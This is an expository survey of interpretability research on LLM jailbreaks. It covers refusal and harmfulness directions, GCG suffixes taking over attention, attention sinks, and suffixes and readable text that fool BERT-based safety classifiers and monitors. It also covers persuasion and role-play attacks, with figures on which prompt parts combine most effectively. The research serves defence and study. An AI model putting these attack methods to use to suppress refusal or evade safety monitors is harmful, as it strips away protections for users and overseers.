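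In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template that follows it. They had noticed that models often stop refusing when those template tokens are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form there.

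At the last token of the request, the states grouped by content, so the state for a harmful request that the model went on to answer was much like the states for harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, the states grouped by behaviour, and the state for the same request was like those for harmless requests that the model answered.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues then took the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request to get a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Chua and colleagues found that the separation varies by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions are closest together around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28.

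Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to opposite answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", as if it now considered the cake dangerous, while adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

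The test shows less clearly what the refusal direction represents. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may be shallow and mostly make the model produce words that express refusal. They added that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering along the direction produces both "No" answers and real refusals.

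The refusal direction probably does not only promote particular English words. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal directions taken from one language also work in others.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also measured both signals on jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal was still high for some prompts. This probably reconciles the two earlier findings, since a suffix can make the model stop refusing without making it judge the request harmless. Other jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal, and which signal falls depends on the kind of attack.

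Part of the 2023 finding also follows from how these models work. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so adding a suffix after the request does not change the vectors at the request's tokens. Any sign of harmfulness in those vectors is still available to later layers. The suffix can only affect whether that sign reaches the positions after it.

### More than one refusal direction

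Averaging yields one direction per layer and position, so it can't show whether there are others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. They looked for vectors whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests but barely changes its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests.

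They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except the zero vector. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, and any arrow drawn in that quarter controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions inside a cone became less reliable as they added dimensions, though larger Qwen models coped with more dimensions than smaller ones.

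Perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them, so a cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

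Several directions came close to meeting this standard. Each new direction tended to have less effect than the one before, but the effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them made harmful answers more common, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the single direction obtained by averaging. This suggests that they aren't all versions of the same signal, since removing the extra ones should then have made little difference.

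Gradient descent may find vectors that can force a model to refuse even though the model never uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt can weaken the signal along one of the independent directions by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded this. The resulting suffixes weakened the signal and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction. A suffix can therefore suppress this second route to refusal, but ordinary GCG suffixes may not, since their search doesn't reward it.

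The directions may also have more in common than the independence test shows, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them on the same target answers, which they generated using the original averaged direction. They note that more varied targets might reveal more distinct mechanisms.

### Safety features that other features suppress

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) studied refusal at a finer scale using transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce a layer's MLP with many separate features. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because the prompt contains nothing they respond to. Others, which the paper calls suppressed features, would respond to the prompt if active features did not inhibit them.

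They selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and switched them off one at a time on harmful requests that the model had refused. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. That criterion is lenient, but some features had very large effects. The strongest, in Gemma-3-4B-IT, reversed 82.5% of the refusals.

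Swain and Dutta then left the safety features alone and strengthened the features that suppress them. When they made the suppressing features eight times as active, the safety features' activity fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers reversed only 5% of refusals. They didn't change the prompt, so suppression inside the model is enough to cause some harmful answers.

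On prompts that had already jailbroken the model, restoring a safety feature to its earlier activity or weakening the features that suppressed it rarely made the model refuse again. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together.

This result and the large effect of switching off a single feature can both be true if the features contribute to a total that has to pass a threshold. Suppose five features each contribute 1 and the model refuses when the total is above 4.5. Switching off one feature reduces the total to 4, so the model complies. A jailbreak that reduces every feature to 0.4 brings the total down to 2, and restoring one of them only raises it to 2.6, so the model still complies.

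If every feature wrote along the refusal direction, the component along that direction could be the sum of their contributions, and the single-direction account would still hold. The evidence for this is mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidate features pointed slightly toward refusal, but in Qwen3-8B, the top-ranked features pointed away from it.

The refusal direction was also a poor detector on the prompts Swain and Dutta used. The signal along it was higher for a harmful prompt that the model had refused than for a benign prompt 54.6% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 45.3% of the time in Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% by chance. A direction can apparently control refusal very effectively and still be a poor predictor of whether the model is about to refuse.

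The jailbreaks in this study were readable rewrites of harmful requests. Swain and Dutta didn't test optimized suffixes, but these may suppress the same features. If so, moderately weakening several features could have the same effect as eliminating one completely.

### Why a weak refusal signal has several possible causes

Copying, persuasion or interference from meaningless tokens could each suppress the refusal signal. Harmless requests also produce a weak refusal signal, so a low reading isn't enough to tell whether a message persuaded the model or disrupted its refusal mechanism.

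If a suffix worked by convincing the model that a request was harmless, the harmfulness signal should fall along with the refusal signal. A harmfulness signal that stays high is therefore evidence against this kind of persuasion. It isn't evidence against a suffix that works by giving the model a role to play or an order to follow, because the model could comply while still registering the request as harmful.

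In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how GCG suffixes shift models' internal states along directions for many other concepts. To make these directions, they had language models write matching stories about each side of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, then subtracted the average internal states. Adding a suffix to harmful requests moved the models' states toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets before the models began to answer.

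In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward a concept that Scherbakov and colleagues call "ciphered-request fulfillment", meaning compliance with requests written in code. The model may be treating the gibberish as a coded message, which would support the persuasion explanation, or it may only detect that the string looks like code, without decoding anything. A random string might also have the same effect. Scherbakov and colleagues chose all their concepts for their relevance to safety and alignment, so the largest shift was bound to have a name related to those topics. They warn that a strong reading can come from a related direction and shouldn't be taken as proof of a specific mechanism.

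Their intervention is more informative than the names. They pushed the models' states in the opposite direction to the shifts and scored how much harmful help the answers gave, from 0 to 1. As a control, they pushed the states equally hard in random directions.

| Model | GCG suffix alone | Pushed in random directions | Pushed against the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
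| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

In Qwen3-8B, a push in a random direction produces about a third of the improvement, perhaps because GCG strings are fragile and almost any disturbance can break them. The rest of the improvement, and nearly all of the smaller improvement in Llama, depends on the direction of the push. The internal shifts therefore help the attack succeed, but reversing them works the same way whether the suffix caused them by copying, persuasion or interference.

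## How a suffix takes over attention before the answer begins

A suffix comes after the request, so it can only stop a refusal by changing what the model computes at later positions. The assistant-start tokens matter most because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last of them.

Arditi and colleagues had seen eight attention heads in one small model shift attention from the request to the suffix at this point. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the same stage on a much larger scale. They tried each of 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B on each of 741 requests, nearly 900,000 prompts in all. This let them compare suffixes that worked and failed on the same request, and count how many requests each suffix worked on.

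### Cutting the suffix off from the assistant-start tokens

Information from a suffix can reach the answer by two routes. Once the model starts writing, each new token can attend to the suffix directly. Before that, the assistant-start tokens can attend to the suffix and store information from it in their vectors. The model predicts the first word of the answer from one of those vectors, and later words can attend to all of them.

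Ben-Tov and colleagues used knockout to block the suffix's route to the answer through the assistant-start tokens. The attack then almost always failed, even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly.

Blocking all attention to the suffix would have been uninformative, because every explanation predicts that the attack would then fail. The useful finding is that the direct route is rarely enough. The suffix has most of its effect before the model writes anything, or through vectors the model has computed by then.

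Blocking a suffix could make an attack fail for a simple reason. If the suffix only makes the model start with "Sure" instead of an apology, blocking it would bring back the apology, and the model would go on to refuse.

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with the opening of the answer already filled in, and the block still usually stopped the attack. The assistant-start tokens must therefore carry something from the suffix that the model keeps using after the opening.

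The block works somewhat less reliably with prefilling than without it. We would expect this, because prefilling is itself an attack and sometimes succeeds without any suffix. Some of the attacks that succeeded despite the block may have done so because of the prefilling, and others may have used the direct route.

Blocking a head's attention to the suffix removes the suffix's contribution to the head's output, but it also increases the head's attention to the request. Either change could bring back the refusal. In the usual version of knockout, the experimenter sets a head's score for the chosen positions to minus infinity before the model turns scores into attention weights. Those positions get a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If a head gave 0.6 of its attention to the suffix, 0.3 to the request and 0.1 to the template, it would now give 0.75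 to the request and 0.25 to the template.

The suffix comes after the request, so its tokens can attend to the request and store information about it. When the assistant-start tokens attend to the suffix's positions, they may therefore also receive a version of the request that the suffix has altered. In these experiments, "information from the suffix" means information from those positions, whatever its original source.

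### Moving the signal into a failed attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching to test whether the signal at the assistant-start tokens is enough for an attack to succeed. They used 300 matched pairs of prompts, each with one attack that worked and one that failed. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal activity at the assistant-start tokens during the successful attack and copied it into the run with the failed one. This often made the failed attack succeed.

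It is important that the two prompts contain the same request. If the requests were different, the patch might carry over the topic of the successful one, or whatever made it easier to get an answer to. When the request is the same, the main remaining difference is how the two suffixes affected the model.

A patch like this is less informative the closer it is to the output. In the last layer, the vector at the last assistant-start token almost determines the first word, so copying it from a successful run would produce the compliant opening whatever the mechanism. Patches in earlier layers are better evidence because the rest of the model still has to turn the copied signal into an answer. The knockout under prefilling is stronger evidence against the explanation that the suffix works by forcing a compliant opening, because the opening is the same with and without the knockout.

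The two experiments show that the attack usually needs this signal and that the signal is often enough for the attack to work. They identify where the suffix acts, but not what it sends there.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the signal at the assistant-start tokens comes from the suffix. The vector $Y_j$ that attention adds at position $j$ is a sum over all the positions that the heads read from, so it can be split into contributions from different parts of the prompt, such as the request and the suffix. If $Y_{T \to j}$ is the contribution from part $T$, its dominance score is

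$$D_T = \frac{Y_{T \to j} \cdot Y_j}{\lVert Y_j \rVert^2}.$$

The numerator measures how far the contribution points in the same direction as the total. Dividing by the squared length of the total makes the scores of all the parts add up to 1.

Suppose, for example, that the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$. The total is $(4, 0)$, with a squared length of 16. The suffix scores $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/16 = 0.75$ and the request scores $(1 \times 4 - 1 \times 0)/16 = 0.25$. The scores always sum to 1, but they are not quite percentages, because a contribution that points against the total gets a negative score and the other scores must then sum to more than 1. If the suffix contributed $(5, 0)$ and the request $(-1, 0)$, the scores would be 1.25 and −0.25.

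The dominance score measures influence better than attention weights alone because it accounts for the vector that a head writes to the residual stream. A head can put most of its attention on a token and still write almost nothing, as induction heads do when nothing matches and they attend to the first token of the prompt instead.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix, including handwritten injections, which are readable instructions to do something else. They use the term hijacking for cases where most of what attention adds just before the answer starts comes from the suffix and little comes from the request. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high on hijacking as the other types.

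In this comparison, GCG suffixes take up more of the signal than readable ones do. This is modest evidence against the simplest version of the view that gibberish suffixes are ordinary persuasion in an unreadable form, because we might then expect them to score about as high as persuasive text. But the same kind of mechanism could still be at work in both. A gibberish suffix could be unusually strong because a search has optimized every token of it, whereas a person who writes an injection also has to produce grammatical English.

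The score also ignores the meaning of what the suffix writes. In the table below, the second coordinate stands for the refusal direction.

| | Suffix writes | Request writes | Total | Suffix's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.75 |
| Case 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 0.75 |

In case 2, the request contributes a refusal signal and the suffix cancels it, as we would expect from a jailbreak. In case 1, the roles are reversed, but the suffix gets the same score. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the size of the suffix's contribution but not its direction, and that it leaves out the MLP layers.

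### Stronger takeovers work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared a suffix's dominance with its universality, their term for the share of requests on which the suffix works. At layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B, the correlation was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. On a Qwen2.5 model it was 0.62.

This relationship is substantial, and a suffix's universality is otherwise hard to predict. GCG optimized each suffix for a single request, so the search did not select for universality. The link may exist because the request has less effect on whether the model refuses when the suffix supplies most of the signal. If the request hardly matters at this stage, replacing it should make little difference.

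A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variation in universality, so most of the variation has other causes. Two equally dominant suffixes could contribute very different information, and one of them might do nothing to prevent a refusal. How well a suffix matches a particular request could also matter.

Dominance is probably part of what makes a suffix universal, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suppressing the takeover while the model runs at least halves the attack's success. The correlation between dominance and universality alone wouldn't show this, since a search that happened to go well might produce suffixes that are both dominant and universal for unrelated reasons.

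### Readable jailbreaks also draw attention away

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a related change in attention with several kinds of jailbreak, so a takeover of attention is weaker evidence that gibberish works in its own way. They measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to the harmful request, and divided it by the attention the same request gets without an attack. A ratio of 1 means that the attack takes no attention away from the request.

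GCG ran for 2,000 steps with 60-token suffixes on 100 harmful requests. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. It started below 1 because even an unoptimized string takes some attention, so the search accounts only for the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The ratio also fell on the other three models tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

Hu and colleagues then looked at many-shot jailbreaking and AutoDAN, an automated method that gradually improves a jailbreak prompt. Both attacks use readable text. Neither has a convenient series of steps from failure to success, so the researchers made one by taking finished attacks and replacing a random share of the tokens around the request with a placeholder, from 100% down to 0%. The more of the attack text they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request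 received.

Readable and unreadable attacks therefore both reduce the model's attention to the request. This weakens any argument that the shift in attention rules out persuasion, since a many-shot prompt or a well-written scenario has the same effect. However, the placeholder experiment lacks a comparison with harmless text of the same length. Identical placeholders may attract less attention than any real text, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in attention to the request is specific to jailbreaks.

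These results are compatible with the finding that GCG suffixes are unusually dominant. Hu and colleagues measured how much attention the request loses, while the dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes to the model's internal state. Many kinds of text could reduce attention to the request, and GCG suffixes could still contribute more than the others in its place.

The takeover account also depends on the string's position. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports that when a GCG string comes before the request, attention at most layers stays mainly on the request even though the attack succeeds. The request's tokens can attend to a string in that position, so the string can change their vectors. The model could then attend to the request as much as usual and still get an altered version of it. Low attention to the request is therefore probably not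 the only way for an attack to succeed.

### Crowding out the request or opposing refusal

A suffix that takes over attention could weaken the refusal signal in two ways. It could draw attention away from the request, so that heads pick up less of what would normally trigger a refusal. It could also add its own signal that points against refusal.

Suppose that a head writes 5 units along the refusal direction per unit of attention on the request. With 0.8 of its attention on the request, it writes 4. If a suffix reduces this attention to 0.3, the head writes only 1.5, even if the suffix's tokens add nothing along that direction, and this drop is crowding out. If the 0.5 of attention lost by the request goes to the suffix, and the suffix's tokens write −2 per unit of attention, the total falls to 0.5, and the additional drop is opposition.

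The difference matters for whether the suffix carries a message. A suffix only has to attract attention to crowd out a request, so its content could be almost anything, but to oppose refusal it has to have an effect in a particular direction. A message that gives the model a role or an order might do that, but so might unrelated tokens whose effects happen to add up.

There is some evidence that suffixes oppose the model's refusal signal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, connects suffixes with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive disproportionate attention from later tokens. Punctuation, template markers and the first token of a prompt often become sinks, and the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to as well. The suffix tokens also change the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these changes add up from layer to layer until little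 of the refusal signal is left.

In the same paper, strengthening the influence of the suffix's sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The 276% increase must be relative, so an attack that worked 20% of the time would work about 75% of the time. These are the largest effects across several models and attacks, so typical effects were presumably smaller. The interventions still show that the influence of these tokens helps cause the attack's success.

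Attention sinks might also explain why removing the punctuation from gibberish prompts broke nearly all of them. Punctuation conveys little, but it may attract the attention that the rest of the string depends on. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion about opposition from the attention heads themselves. They worked backwards from the refusal direction in a middle layer, through the heads' weights, to estimate how much each earlier head contributes to it. They compared these contributions on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful attack.

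Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but contributed much less under attack. The attack tokens took attention from the request, and when Yin and colleagues split these heads' outputs by source token, they found that the attack tokens also contributed negatively to refusal. Suppressing eight of these heads on requests that the model normally refused raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to over 95%.

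Other heads, mostly in middle layers, responded even more strongly to harmful requests when an attack was present. Removing them substantially weakened the safety signal in those layers. So an attack can succeed without completely taking over attention at the assistant-start tokens, and it can leave much of the model's reaction to harm in place. This is consistent with the earlier finding that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high.

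This study provides limited evidence about gibberish suffixes. Yin and colleagues combined GCG with AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and another attack that uses readable text, so the pattern may come mainly from the readable attacks. They started with about 10,000 attack attempts but kept only 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because few attacks succeeded. Their method of working backwards traces only the attention heads and leaves out the MLP layers in between. They describe suppressing the early heads as sufficient for a jailbreak, but say that real attacks may also work in other ways.

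Ball and colleagues, who linked a suffix's transfer to its push away from refusal, add evidence from suffixes alone. They found that movement perpendicular to the refusal direction matters less, though how much varies by model. A suffix that simply filled the state with unrelated material would cause a lot of perpendicular movement. Since this movement seems to matter less, the size of a suffix's contribution probably can't explain its success unless the contribution also points away from refusal.

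### What the takeover implies for copying and persuasion

The knockout under prefilling is further evidence against a simple version of the copying explanation, in which induction heads copy an agreeable phrase from the suffix and the model continues from there.

More flexible versions of both the copying and persuasion explanations remain possible. Whether the suffix makes the model continue a pattern in the prompt or gives it an instruction or a role, attention heads at the assistant-start tokens would have to read that information from the suffix. In both cases, the suffix would supply a large part of the attention output, and cutting it off would stop the attack. Measuring how much information moves from the suffix to these tokens therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

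The results narrow the persuasion explanation a little. A person who reads a persuasive message weighs it against the request. With the most universal suffixes, the request contributes so little at the assistant-start tokens that little is left to weigh. This seems more like drowning out the request than arguing for it. But a command to ignore everything else could also reduce the request's contribution and produce a high dominance score.

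### The same question in safety classifiers

Attention can only move information already stored at the suffix's positions, so an earlier stage must put it there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examined this stage in four safety classifiers, which are models that label a message safe or unsafe. All four belong to the BERT family of older language models, in which every token can attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it.

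The researchers used patching to trace how GCG strings get these classifiers to accept harmful messages, and found the same two stages in all four. First, the MLPs in early layers produce a signal at the suffix's positions. Attention then carries that signal to the rest of the message. The patching implicated the attention keys at the suffix's positions. Because keys help determine how much attention a position receives, the early signal may also be what draws attention to the suffix.

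Independent searches produced strings that activate the same small set of MLP neurons. This suggests that the strings exploit a few specific weaknesses in the classifiers, rather than each exploiting its own quirk of the model's weights.

The researchers also worked out what these neurons respond to, and used this to write readable text that fooled both the classifiers and NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large. At least some of what the gibberish contained could therefore be put into ordinary words, which supports the idea that such strings have content. That content is hardly persuasion, though, because a classifier has no role to adopt or order to obey. The paper describes the neurons as detecting shortcuts, which are features that help a classifier guess the right label on ordinary data but have little to do with whether a message is harmful. A shortcut could be a topic or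 style common in harmless messages.

Copying doesn't fit well either, because a classifier only chooses a label and has no compliant opening to reproduce or text to continue. GCG can therefore defeat a safety-trained model without copying or persuasion, at least when the model's only task is to classify.

Chat models may work differently, because their tokens can attend only to earlier positions and refusal depends on more than a single label. But the comparison reveals a gap in the evidence from Gemma. The dominance score attributes each contribution to the position that attention reads from, regardless of which part of the model produced it. If chat models have the same two stages, the early MLP layers will have determined much of what a suffix contributes before the takeover is visible at the assistant-start tokens.

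## What role-play, persuasion and disguise do inside the model

Readable jailbreaks are a useful comparison for optimized suffixes because they clearly have meaning. When a prompt gives a model a role in plain English, researchers can measure how the role changes the model's internal state, then check whether a gibberish suffix causes the same changes.

### Kinds of readable attack

Role-play attacks ask the model to play a character or set the harmful request inside a fictional or professional scenario. Persuasion attacks give the model reasons to comply, such as an expert's endorsement or an emotional appeal. Disguises change the form of the request, for instance by turning it into a programming exercise or putting it in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. Many prompts combine these methods. For example, a user who claims to be a forensic scientist is both claiming authority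 and creating a professional scenario.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of persuasion. They collected 40 techniques from research in fields such as psychology and marketing, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each one. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests but answered some rewritten ones in each of 14 categories of harm. Logical arguments and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats were generally less effective.

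In a second experiment, the researchers tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 requests, for up to ten rounds. After three rounds, they had harmful answers to 68% of the requests from Llama-2-7B, 86% from GPT-3.5, 88% from GPT-4 and none from the two Claude models of the time. With up to ten rounds, the rates for the first three models reached 92–94%. A request counted as a success if any of its attempts worked, and each request got up to 400 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 98% of requests would eventually succeed, so the 92–94% figure doesn't show that a typical persuasive message works.

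Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after three rounds is weak support for this, because it amounts to one request out of 50.

Rewriting a request can also make it milder. One of the persuasive prompts asks only for a high-level description of some dangerous chemistry. If a model answers, the argument may have influenced it, or it may have classified the new request as less harmful. In the second case, the persuasion works partly as a disguise.

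*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) automated the attacks further by having reasoning models write the persuasion themselves. The models mostly used strategies from their instructions, and in about 44% of cases they hid the request in technical jargon, which again is closer to disguise than to persuasion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) condensed the 40 techniques into six groups, including appeals to authority, false urgency and coercion.

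These attacks still work on small open models. In tests by Chua and colleagues, persuasive rewrites succeeded on 65.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 72.8% to Qwen2.5-7B. A code disguise succeeded on 35.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 68.8% to the 70B version. Chua and colleagues attribute the higher rates on larger models to a better understanding of adversarial prompts. GCG has tended to do worse on larger models, which suggests that its strings don't depend on the model's ability to understand them.

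### Matched requests inside a role-play

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) is the most detailed study of what role-play does inside a model. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They placed both in four handwritten role-play prompts, or wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical study.

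A long role-play prompt changes a model's internal state in many ways unrelated to harm. Both requests in a pair get the same wrapper, so subtracting one state from the other removes most of those changes and leaves mainly the model's response to the harmful goal.

The researchers tested four models on two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the set. The average refusal rate across the four wrappers fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

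Some of the fall in refusal could come from a difference in system messages rather than from the role-play. For three of the models, the plain prompts included a short system message that called the model a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. But Gemma showed the same pattern, and its prompts had no system message in either condition because its chat template has no place for one.

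### The contrast at the request and before the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues used the same difference of averages that yields a refusal direction, but took it between the harmful requests and their matched harmless counterparts. Let $r$ be this difference, or contrast, for plain requests and $\delta$ the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

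$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two contrasts. A score of 1 means that the wrapper leaves the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

They calculated the score at the tokens of the request itself, where they call it harmfulness retention, and at the assistant-start tokens, where they call it refusal transfer. The table gives the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The retention column covers requests that the model stopped refusing when they were placed inside the wrapper.

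| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, role-play | Retention at the request | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | none refused |

With role-play, the models still separate harmful from harmless almost as strongly at the request as they do without it, but most of that separation is gone just before the answer. In Llama, the contrast between harmful and harmless keeps 99% of its length at the request and has a cosine of 0.81 with the original, which gives a score of about 0.80. It shrinks to 29% of its length at the assistant-start tokens and turns further from its original direction, with a cosine of 0.47.

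Retention was about the same when the model still refused, at 0.74 to 0.83, so the strength of the harm signal at the request doesn't distinguish role-plays that work from those that fail. The two groups differ at the assistant-start tokens, and this difference remained when the researchers used one common reference for both groups and left out wrappers with few refusals.

As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, part of the gap between the two places is unavoidable, because instructions after the request cannot change the vectors at the request's tokens. The measurements therefore show where the contrast is strong and where it is weak, but they don't show that a signal from the request is lost between the two places.

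The researchers also edited the states at the assistant-start tokens without changing the prompt. Adding back the missing part of the contrast restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. Removing the contrast on plain requests made the models stop refusing up to 96.8% of them. These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, on the same requests that supplied the directions, so they overstate how well the edits would work elsewhere. In Qwen3-14B, adding back the missing part raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under one wrapper and by 0.2 under another.

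The pattern of high retention and low transfer also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, in role-plays written by other language models, and in Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode on. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.1% of the AdvBench requests inside the wrappers.

### Scenario and instructions together

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tested every combination of these parts. They call the closing instructions a suffix, but these are ordinary sentences, not GCG strings. The table shows averages over three models, both sets of requests and all four wrappers. Harmful compliance is the share of answers that give concrete help with a harmful goal.

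| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 points of harmful compliance, and the instructions alone add 12.5. Together they add almost 52 points, although their separate effects sum to only about 18. The persona adds little by itself but adds 14.4 points when the other two parts are present.

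We would expect an interaction like this if the model interprets the prompt as a whole, since instructions to write up an exercise make more sense once the prompt has described one. But it could also arise without that interpretation if the model refuses only while a refusal signal stays above a threshold, since two reductions that are each too small to end refusal might end it together. GCG strings also depend heavily on their tokens acting in combination, so an interaction between parts can't show that a prompt works by conveying a message.

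The size of the interaction also depends on how the answers were labelled. A language model judged them, and in the four-model version of this experiment it marked about 16% as uncertain. If all the uncertain and unclassified answers were labelled in the way least favourable to the interaction, it could disappear or reverse. Adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still increase harmful compliance.

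The table also shows that a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Combining a persona with a scenario leaves almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance is 15 points higher with the second combination.

### Three heads in layer 15

Chowdhury and colleagues used patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find the parts of the model that carry these effects. For each request, they ran the model with and without the scenario, keeping the closing instructions in both runs. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the assistant-start tokens from the run without the scenario into the run with it.

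Replacing the output of three heads in layer 15 cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points on 258 requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Doing the same to every head in that layer cut it by only 37.2 points, so some of the other heads probably reduce compliance. Replacing the output of random groups of three heads had no comparable effect, except for one group that included one of the selected heads.

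Copying the three heads' outputs the other way, from the run with the scenario into the run without it, raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. The scenario's effect therefore depends heavily on these heads, but their outputs alone don't fully reproduce it. The closing instructions act through other parts of the model. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5.

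The researchers guessed that the layer-15 heads distinguish acting something out from analyzing it, so they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in this respect. The model refused whenever the prompt asked it to explain how to carry out a harmful activity, but often gave harmful answers when the prompt asked for an analysis. Patching the heads from the first kind of prompt into the second reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, consistent with their guess. However, patching between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed harmful compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads respond to the wording, and the study found no stable meaning behind their response.

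The authors also looked for a route from the layer-10 MLP through the layer-12 heads and didn't find one. Restoring the heads to their original outputs left the MLP's effect unchanged. They conclude that these parts influence refusal but don't claim to have found a circuit.

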